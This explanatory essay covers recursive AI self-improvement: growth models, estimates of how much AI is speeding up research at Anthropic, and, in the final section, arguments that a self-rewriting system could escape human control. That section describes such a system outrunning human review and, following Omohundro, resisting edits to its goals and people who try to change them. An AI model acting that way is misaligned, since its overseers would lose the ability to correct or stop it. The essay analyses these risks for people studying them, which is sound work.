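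In the r = 1.5 case, the lengths add up to a finite total even if the doublings never end:

12 / (1 − 0.794) ≈ 58 months

The formula therefore gives infinite efficiency after 58 months, which cannot happen. At the start of the 27th doubling, the software would be 67 million times as efficient as it was originally, and it would have less than a day to double again. No large training run finishes that quickly, and there is a limit to how efficient software can become on a fixed set of computers. Something the formula leaves out must therefore slow the growth before the 58 months are up. The formula may still describe the earlier doublings well.

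Whether growth speeds up is a separate question from how fast it is. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, the first five doublings take about ten months and make the software 32 times as efficient. If r is 1.5 but the first doubling takes 12 months, the software has not yet doubled after ten months. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that a loop can become self-amplifying before anyone can see an acceleration, and that progress can be rapid without self-amplification.

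### How large r is

People can estimate r before AI does all the research, by comparing how fast software improves with how fast human research effort accumulates. If efficiency doubles every nine months while total effort doubles every 12, r is 12/9, or 1.33. Forethought collected estimates of this kind, most of them from the research group Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
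| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson gave the most weight to the estimate for image recognition, which has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate in the last row is much rougher. It is a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year divided by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

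Eth and Davidson then adjusted their estimates of r upwards. Most of the estimates cover only training efficiency. They leave out new abilities and improvements such as better harnesses, which multiply the gains from better training. Eth and Davidson thought that accounting for each omission might double r, and they settled on a range of 1 to 4. But researchers made all the past gains while their computing power was growing quickly, and some of those gains may have depended on that growth. For fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson cut the range to between 0.5 and 2.

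That range includes both a fizzle and an explosion, and much of it is based on judgement. Counting researchers is also a crude measure of research because it ignores how good they are. Finally, r will not stay constant, because it must fall to zero as software approaches the best that the hardware allows. Nobody knows how far away that limit is.

Later estimates have not settled the question. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, relies on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

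*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a lower estimate of 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. Its main estimate of efficiency is based on the computing power needed to run a model, which determines how many AI researchers can run on a given set of computers. The paper also drops the assumption that AI does all the research. AI's share of research tasks must then also grow quickly enough, or the tasks left to people will limit the pace of progress. This second condition has its own threshold of 1, and the paper's central estimate for it is 3.45.

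Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and growth kept accelerating in 49% of them. He warns that this share is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. More usefully, he found that the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

Small differences in r around the threshold have a limited effect in the short run. If the first doubling takes 12 months, software would be about 21 times as efficient after five years with an r of 0.9, 32 times with an r of 1, and 55 times with an r of 1.1. The three paths would diverge dramatically only later, if r stays constant that long.

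### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the strength of the loop while people still do part of the research. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human staff or computing power. In their model, it would if the product of three quantities were greater than 1:

returns to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of efficiency on AI ability

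They set the first quantity to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their figures imply that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the next doubling to come as quickly, those 4.5 points have to double the amount of research done, so each point has to increase it by roughly 15%.

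They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% per point, based on the 16 points that Anthropic's models gained after February 2025 and a survey in which the company's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up. At that rate, 4.5 points multiply research effort by about 1.5 instead of 2, and each doubling takes around 35% longer than the last. The loop would then behave much like the r = 0.7 column in the table.

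Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect the effect to be growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Two of the coauthors, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, called the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and said they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

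The model also allows for growth spurts that end. Suppose training an AI system involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if that process needed no computing power at all, total efficiency would only double. Other spurts end at a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed on that chip.

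The total also doesn't have to come from one company. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that when organisations share improvements, their combined research can become self-amplifying even if no single organisation's research would do so alone. This would be an intelligence explosion without the local jump that Yudkowsky describes.

### Why the length of each round matters

These formulas treat improvement as continuous, as if every discovery immediately helped all the research under way. Real improvements arrive in rounds, because someone has to build, test and deploy each new version before it can help with the next. The philosopher Toby Ord works out the consequences in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He calls the length of one round the generation time, which for a self-rewriting system is close to what earlier sections called cycle time.

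If no round can be shorter than some fixed minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each adds a finite gain, so efficiency cannot become infinite by then. To reach infinity, the rounds have to shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period. Rounds of two years, one year, six months and so on shorten fast enough, because they add up to four years. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also keep getting shorter, but their total grows without limit.

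Growth can keep accelerating even with a minimum generation time. In the earlier r = 1.5 case, if new software starts helping only at the end of each three-month round, efficiency rises by 16% in the first round, more than doubles in the 20th, and grows almost eightfold in the 24th. Efficiency never becomes infinite, but its growth keeps speeding up. The acceleration stops only if there is also a limit on how much one round can add.

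Ord finds such a limit plausible and sketches a takeoff in four phases. AI ability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the research, rounds shorten and growth accelerates. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, growth levels off as the system nears a ceiling. That ceiling could be well below the highest intelligence that physics allows, for example because the system lacks data on some subjects.

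In the simplest models, Ord and Cunningham et al. give the same condition for acceleration: a 1% rise in the level of AI must raise the speed of progress by more than 1%. Both also say that meeting this condition once does not guarantee an explosion. Cunningham et al. point out that the strength of each link in the loop can change, and Ord shows that we cannot tell from measurements over a limited period whether growth is heading for infinity.

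The two analyses differ mainly in the questions they address. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close today's loop is to the threshold, but their model doesn't include how long a round takes. Ord analyzes the length of a round but doesn't estimate whether AI research has reached the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore want to know how companies divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers, while Ord wants companies to report their generation times.

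As Ord points out, whether AI progress is accelerating depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo, the standard rating for players. But Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. The claim that AI progress is heading for infinity depends less on the scale, because if a quantity becomes infinite, so does its logarithm.

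### What could slow the loop

The model already accounts for diminishing returns, which slow progress. When r is below 1, good ideas run out faster than the workforce can grow. Limited computing power for experiments could also slow progress, because even a million AI researchers might achieve little if they had no computers to test their ideas on. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024, and final training runs only 10%.

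In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. The two versions of their model gave conflicting results. Chan and colleagues take this evidence to mean that a software explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and that nobody knows whether they do.

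The usual reply is that better systems need fewer or smaller experiments. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can train twice as many models of a given ability. AI researchers could also catch bugs before experiments start and stop experiments once the results are clear. Small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

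This reply is strong for improvements that work the same way in models of every size, but weaker for ideas that help only in the largest ones. If each new model uses all the computing power available, a full-size experiment still takes as much computing power as before, however efficient the software is. Some evidence suggests that this matters. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which algorithms for early training improved efficiency by about 2.5 times a year in the largest models, but only 1.5 times a year in small ones. They add that companies may have found this kind of improvement because they were building ever larger models, and might find other kinds if their computing power stopped growing.

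Some steps may not speed up at all. If 10% of the work keeps its old pace and AI does the rest m times faster, the whole goes faster by

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/m)

For m = 10 this is 5.3, and for m = 100 it is 9.2. However large m gets, it never exceeds 10.

The limit is firm only if every project needs all of its parts in fixed proportions. Suppose instead that the remaining 10% consists of tasks only people can do. They could then concentrate on those tasks, and AI might partly make up for a shortage of human work by doing more of something else. In Tadepalli's model the maximum speed-up with 10% of tasks left to people is

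10^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily one kind of research work can replace another. With σ = 0 the answer is 10, as before. With his main value of 0.61, it is about 370. Waiting is closer to the σ = 0 case, because no amount of extra programming makes a crop ripen sooner.

The share of work left to people can also shrink. Tadepalli estimates that AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human work each time the length of task it can complete doubles. Two doublings would cut a 10% human share to 1.6%, and even the strict limit would rise from 10 to about 62. But his estimate comes from 96 tasks, mostly in software, so it gives little idea of how quickly AI could take over work in laboratories, factories or fields.

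Training is one of the slower steps even in software. The largest runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Developers could shorten them by accepting a smaller gain in ability. In Forethought's example, a 30-fold improvement in training efficiency could cut each run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for building a better model. Improving the harness doesn't require a long training run, though Ord expects such gains to run out quickly if the model never changes.

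### The brake that sensors add

A system that learns from the physical world also has to wait for new measurements, which can limit how fast it improves. Suppose each new version of a forecasting system needs three months of fresh readings before anyone can tell whether it works, and no version more than doubles efficiency. Each doubling then takes at least three months. In the r = 1.5 case, the doublings shorten as before until the seventh, which takes exactly three months and ends in month 47. Every later doubling also takes three months, so efficiency grows at a constant rate of 16-fold a year.

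| Shortest possible doubling | Acceleration stops after | Efficiency after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | the eleventh doubling | about 170,000 times the start |
| 3 months | the seventh doubling | about 2,800 times |
| 6 months | the fourth doubling | about 280 times |
| 12 months | the first doubling | 32 times |

The last row matches the r = 1 case exactly. If a system can learn only one useful lesson from each spring's floods, high returns to research don't speed up its progress, because it has to wait until the next spring for another lesson.

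A worldwide network can lower this minimum a little. Snow melts in the Alps and the Andes about six months apart, so gauges in both hemispheres would give a flood forecaster two melt seasons a year, if lessons from one range apply to the other. Testing on old readings helps more, because the forecaster then has to wait only for evidence the records don't contain.

The reply that better systems need fewer experiments also applies here, but only partly. A more capable system could choose more informative trials and learn more from each reading. In the earlier irrigation example, it might need far fewer fields, but it would still have to wait for the harvest unless it found an early sign that reliably predicted the yield, such as leaf colour after two weeks.

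### Three kinds of loop

A system's takeoff speed therefore depends heavily on which parts of the world its loop has to pass through.

| What the loop includes | How long a round takes | What mainly limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | seconds for a harness, months for a large training run | computing power for experiments |
| Software and physical feedback | hours for weather, months for a crop | waiting for outcomes |
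| Also chips, sensors and robots | months to decades | factories, materials and construction |

The software-only loop is the most likely route to a takeoff that is fast by Bostrom's measure. AI research suits this loop unusually well because an agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result entirely within the data centre. Chan and colleagues contrast this with biology, where progress may depend on slower, noisier and more expensive feedback from real experiments.

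The first two loops can run at different speeds inside one system. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. The narrow ones could accelerate without the broad ones. A flood system might become superhuman at rewriting its own code within a year and still be little better at predicting how a river behaves when a dam fails. A sudden jump in software could still spread to physical tasks, for example if the system found a way to learn much more from each observation. How closely the two kinds of progress are linked is perhaps the most important unknown for the sensor scenario, since it determines whether physical limits would slow the whole takeoff or only part of it.

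A system that could also build its own hardware would no longer be limited to a fixed amount of computing power. It could make more chips for its experiments and put sensors where its forecasts are worst. Returns to hardware research have been high. Forethought cites estimates of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, although both may be too high. But each round of improvement takes much longer. Ord's example is replacing today's most advanced method of printing circuits onto chips, which takes decades.

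Money can close this larger loop before robots do. An AI company that earns more from better models can buy more chips and data, which it can use to make its models better still. Cunningham and colleagues include this in their model, where the combined strength of the software and economic loops has to exceed 1 for AI progress to accelerate. They roughly estimate the software loop at 0.56, so the economic loops would have to add more than 0.44. Nobody has good estimates of how strong the economic loops are, and Cunningham and colleagues expect them to work more slowly than the software loop. If the economic loops are strong enough, progress could accelerate, but at a pace set largely by how fast people, or eventually robots, can build factories and power stations.

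## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

People can already measure part of the software-only loop, because AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. This work happens inside data centres without worldwide sensors, so the evidence can show whether better models speed up work on their successors, but not how much a flood forecaster would learn from more river gauges or how to shorten the wait for the next thaw. People still take part in the research, so a faster pace does not prove that a system could improve itself alone.

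Nor does a pace that doubles once amount to an intelligence explosion, in which the pace would keep rising.

### What eight times as much code is worth

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025.

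Anthropic itself says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Models may use more lines than a person would to do the same thing. In an early-2025 trial by METR, developers' changes were between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they were allowed to use AI. Because AI makes code easier to write, people also build things they would not have bothered with before, such as an elaborate chart of a project's tasks. Writing code is also only part of a researcher's job.

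Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues do not all accept his assumptions, tried to work out what the extra code is worth. In his simplest model, researchers used to spend half their time coding, and

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold and output only about doubles.

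The 2.8 estimate depends little on how well code can substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers soon have all the code they need and turn to other tasks. An eightfold rise in code would then mean that AI had made coding about 23 times faster, which would free a lot of their time. If code is a good substitute, researchers code nearly all day, and a fourfold speed-up is enough to explain the rise. Kwa gets 2.75 in one case and 3.07 in the other. He settles on about 2.5, partly because AI probably helps less with the most important code. The model assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, but some may write more code simply because it has become more fun.

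Even if each researcher produced 2.8 times as much, progress would speed up by less than that, because experiments also need computing power. Using a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Kwa raises 2.8 to the power 0.55 and gets an overall speed-up of about 1.8 times.

In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, than they would have without AI. The median answer was four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what the exact question was and how long staff spent answering it.

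There are good reasons to doubt such answers. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them about 20% slower. That slowdown no longer holds with newer models, as METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report, and many developers are now so unwilling to work without AI that METR can no longer run the trial reliably. But nobody has shown that people have become better at judging their own speed. In a later survey by METR (2026), respondents reported a median gain of three times in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they were thinking of the earlier result.

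In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR considered the staff survey cited in the report weak evidence about risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. These criticisms were about Anthropic's reasoning and are not evidence that AI wasn't speeding up research. Six months later, METR found that AI probably had sped up research substantially before automating all of it.

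### Two years of progress in one

A more direct test measures how fast the models themselves are improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did this with unusual access to the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of the company's models.

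METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result is sensitive to the method. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure is lower either because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise, or because Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

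It also matters which models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump in ability at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. Including the company's unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend. The distinction is important because, unlike a single jump, a higher rate of progress keeps adding to ability.

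METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, on the simplest reading AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Using the 1.4 figure for all developers, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.3 times the old rate.

Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of AI ability had accelerated earlier, around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That acceleration apparently came from the new kind of model, but on a chart it would look much like one caused by AI doing research. METR thinks such factors probably played a part in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident the change is not explained by faster growth in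 training compute (the computing power used to train models).

Outsiders cannot check how METR arrived at the 80% because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, including that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The public therefore has a fairly well-documented estimate of how fast the models are improving, but much less documentation of why.

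Anthropic's own statements moved in the same direction during 2026. In April it described AI's contribution as "well short" of a lasting doubling in the pace of progress. In August it said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August document was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

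The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it to define "dramatically accelerated" progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed that line. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but judged it plausible that they had already passed its early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the review and did not see the redacted evidence. The plausible range of 1.3 to 3 includes values on both sides of two, so the rule is hard to apply.

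### What a doubling implies

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra's argument has two steps. Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better algorithms. AI mainly speeds up the search for algorithms, so that part has to more than double to make the total double. If software supplied a share s of past progress, the new rate of software progress, k, has to satisfy

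s × k + (1 − s) = 2, so k = 1 + 1/s

The search for algorithms requires both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power grows no faster than before, researchers have to work k² times as fast to make the search k times as fast.

| Share of past progress due to software | Software progress must speed up by | Researchers must speed up by |
|---|---|---|
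| 1/2 | 3 times | 9 times |
| 2/3 | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| 4/5 | 2.3 times | 5.1 times |

Cotra allows for a range of 4 to 9 times. She raises her estimate to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas faster, so AI has to help more and more just to keep research at double speed. Anthropic's staff informally put their speed-up from internal models at about 12.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, which suggests that software's share was large. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders have typically overestimated the number. If Kaplan is right, the bottom row of the table is closer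 to the truth than the top one, and a smaller speed-up is enough to explain the doubling.

Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because both experiments and final training runs need computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025), an earlier outside study, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If research inputs only tripled each year, r in the growth model would be about 1.6 instead of 1, though the result depends heavily on how each quantity is measured.

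Even a fivefold speed-up is hard to reconcile with Kwa's estimate of 2.5. Timing explains part of the difference, since Kwa used code figures from the spring and METR's assessment runs to October. He also counted only the help researchers get from coding agents. But for both figures to be right, AI would have had to become far more useful in a few months, or help a lot with work other than coding. Otherwise, METR's estimate of a doubling is too high, AI caused less of the doubling than METR thinks, or Cotra's formula gives too large a speed-up.

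The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its AI 2027 scenario, sharply shortened its timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the contributing forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

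The forecasters' main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research, so their forecast adds little independent support for that speed-up. The forecast is their view of what will follow if the estimate is right and progress keeps compounding. Cotra makes a similar extrapolation, which leads to superintelligence within a year, and calls it naive.

### Longer tasks, but tidy ones

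METR also tracks AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR usually takes the average time of those who succeed as its length. Models then attempt the same tasks several times each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

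Here t is the time a task takes a person, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures task difficulty rather than how long the model works. Models usually finish several times faster than people.

The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, growing roughly tenfold a year. METR's older tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so METR added longer tasks, on which public models reach up to 27 hours. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat skilled people who tried the same tasks.

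The time-horizon scale is less even than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. This makes the early part of METR's trend less impressive, but it affects the recent part less because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by March 2025.

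A larger problem is that most of METR's tasks come with clear instructions and results that a program can check. The people who set the times also had little background knowledge of the projects, so METR compares them with a new employee or a freelancer. A 27-hour time horizon therefore does not mean that a model can do 27 hours of an experienced researcher's work. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks and do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

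*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues against extrapolating from such tasks, using data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Naam used benchmark scores and METR's trend to estimate how long a task each company's models should manage with 80% success. His estimates were 33 times the length OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times the length Google observed. The length OpenAI observed also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts.

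Naam's comparison is a serious objection to any forecast that treats the task lengths on METR's chart as the lengths of real projects AI can complete. It is a weaker objection to METR's finding about Anthropic, which concerns the rate of improvement and covers only well-specified tasks. But if real research depends mostly on other kinds of work, models could improve twice as fast on benchmarks without helping researchers twice as much.

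METR's November tests included some of that other work. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, a small piece of open-ended research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results are from November 2026, so newer models have not yet made them outdated. But Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness may not last.

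Both results make sense given how developers train models. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer quickly, as in coding and mathematics. A new research direction may take months to produce results, and even then it can be hard to tell whether the idea was good or the researchers were lucky.

### What people still do

Models can already do much of the research when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster without failing a set of checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so we can't infer much from the 52-fold speedup about real training runs, but the results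 show how much the models improved in a year.

Anthropic also asked a group of Claude agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, which is a problem in AI safety. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

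A model's ability to choose what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

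Anthropic had picked moments when people chose badly, so it ran the same test on 127 moments when they had chosen well. The models won only about 20% of those. Taken at face value, the 64% and 20% figures imply that a model would do better than the researcher overall only if more than two-thirds of the researcher's decisions were bad. Anthropic has released stronger models since April, so these figures may already be too low.

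Researchers have long disagreed about what such results mean. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes a July 2025 workshop where some participants thought full automation was coming and others thought AI was just another software tool. The second view is harder to defend now that models write most of one leading company's code. But Anthropic still considers models much worse than people at choosing goals, and its staff say people are still better at seeing the bigger picture.

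Faster coding has also shifted delays to other steps. Anthropic's engineers now produce code faster than people can review it, and its researchers have more ideas than they can pursue. An automated reviewer checks every proposed change, and Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. It is useful alongside human review but far from a replacement for it. The table shows how people and AI divide the work at Anthropic, but other companies may divide it differently.

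| Stage | What AI does now | What people do now |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Suggests experiments within a given problem | Choose the problem and the goal |
| Writing code | Writes most of it | Direct the work and review changes |
| Running experiments | Designs, runs and repeats them when the goal is clear | Correct or take over when the work goes wrong |
| Judging results | Checks code and scores results against set rules | Set the rules and decide which results to trust |
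| Deciding on release | Supplies some of the test results | Make the decision, with outside evaluators such as METR reviewing some of the evidence |

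## Whether such a system could escape human control

People lose control of an AI system when they can no longer correct, limit or stop it. This has not happened at Anthropic, where people still set the research goals and decide which models to release. There are four arguments that a self-rewriting system could escape control, based on its speed, its goals, its reach and people's dependence on it. Only the argument about goals requires an assumption about what the system is trying to do.

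### Speed

1. A self-rewriting system can adopt new versions faster than people can review them.
2. A review covers only the version that people examined.
3. Therefore, the version they approve will not be the version that is running.

Suppose a review takes two weeks and the system adopts one change a day. By the time the reviewers approve version 1, version 15 is running. If they start on the newest version each time, they will complete 26 reviews a year, and each approval will be 14 changes out of date. If every change has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance that at least one of those 14 did so is

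1 − 0.99^14 ≈ 13%

With 14 teams, people could review every version, but each approval would still come two weeks late.

Adoption could wait for human approval. The system would keep writing candidates and switch every two weeks to the one people had just approved, so the running version would be two to four weeks behind the newest candidate. The rule would also have to cover the developer's own use, because an unapproved candidate that writes the next one is already in use. But if only approved versions may write edits, each round of recursive improvement takes at least two weeks, however fast the system could otherwise go.

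Competition discourages this kind of waiting. Even if the review causes only a delay, a rival that skips it stays two to four weeks ahead. If efficiency doubles every three months, the rival is 11% to 24% more efficient. If efficiency doubles every two weeks, the rival is two to four times as efficient. Waiting therefore leaves a developer only slightly behind while progress is slow, but furthest behind during a takeoff, when people would need the wait most.

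Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a critic's complaint that Anthropic's latest safety policy dropped a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility and argued that a company has far more influence on the industry's safety standards if it is at the frontier. On that view, falling behind is bad for safety, which makes waiting even harder to justify. Still, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training this year to improve safety.

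### Goals

1. A capable system chooses its actions, including edits to itself, by how well they serve its present goals.
2. A later version with different goals would serve the present ones less well.
3. Therefore, the system will avoid edits that change its goals and will resist people who try to change them.

This argument comes from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) uses "drives" to mean tendencies that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. For example, a system built to keep streets dry would reject an edit that changed its goal to only saving electricity, because more streets would then flood.

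The usual reply is that a trained network may not choose its actions this way. Even for an ideal planner, the conclusion depends on how the planner evaluates an edit. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked this out mathematically. Their agent has a utility function, which is a formal goal that scores each moment between 0 and 1. It ranks plans by the expected value of

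u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the scores and γ is a number below 1 that makes later moments count for less. Any action can include an edit to the agent's goal or to its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions.

The earlier example of the drainage pumps shows how the results differ. Streets flood on 8% of days if the pumps stay on and 16% if they stay off. An agent scores 1 for each dry day and 0 for each flooded one, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, so an endless run of dry days is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Keeping the pumps on is worth 9.2, and keeping them off is worth 8.4. Suppose the agent considers replacing its goal with one that gives every day a score of 1. It would then have no reason to run the pumps, so we assume it would leave them off.

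| Type of agent | How it evaluates the edit | With the edit | Without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | by the goal it would have afterwards | 10 | 9.2 | makes the edit |
| Ignorant | by its present goal, assuming that its behaviour stays the same | 9.2 | 9.2 | may or may not make it |
| Realistic | by its present goal, allowing for its changed behaviour | 8.4 | 9.2 | rejects the edit |

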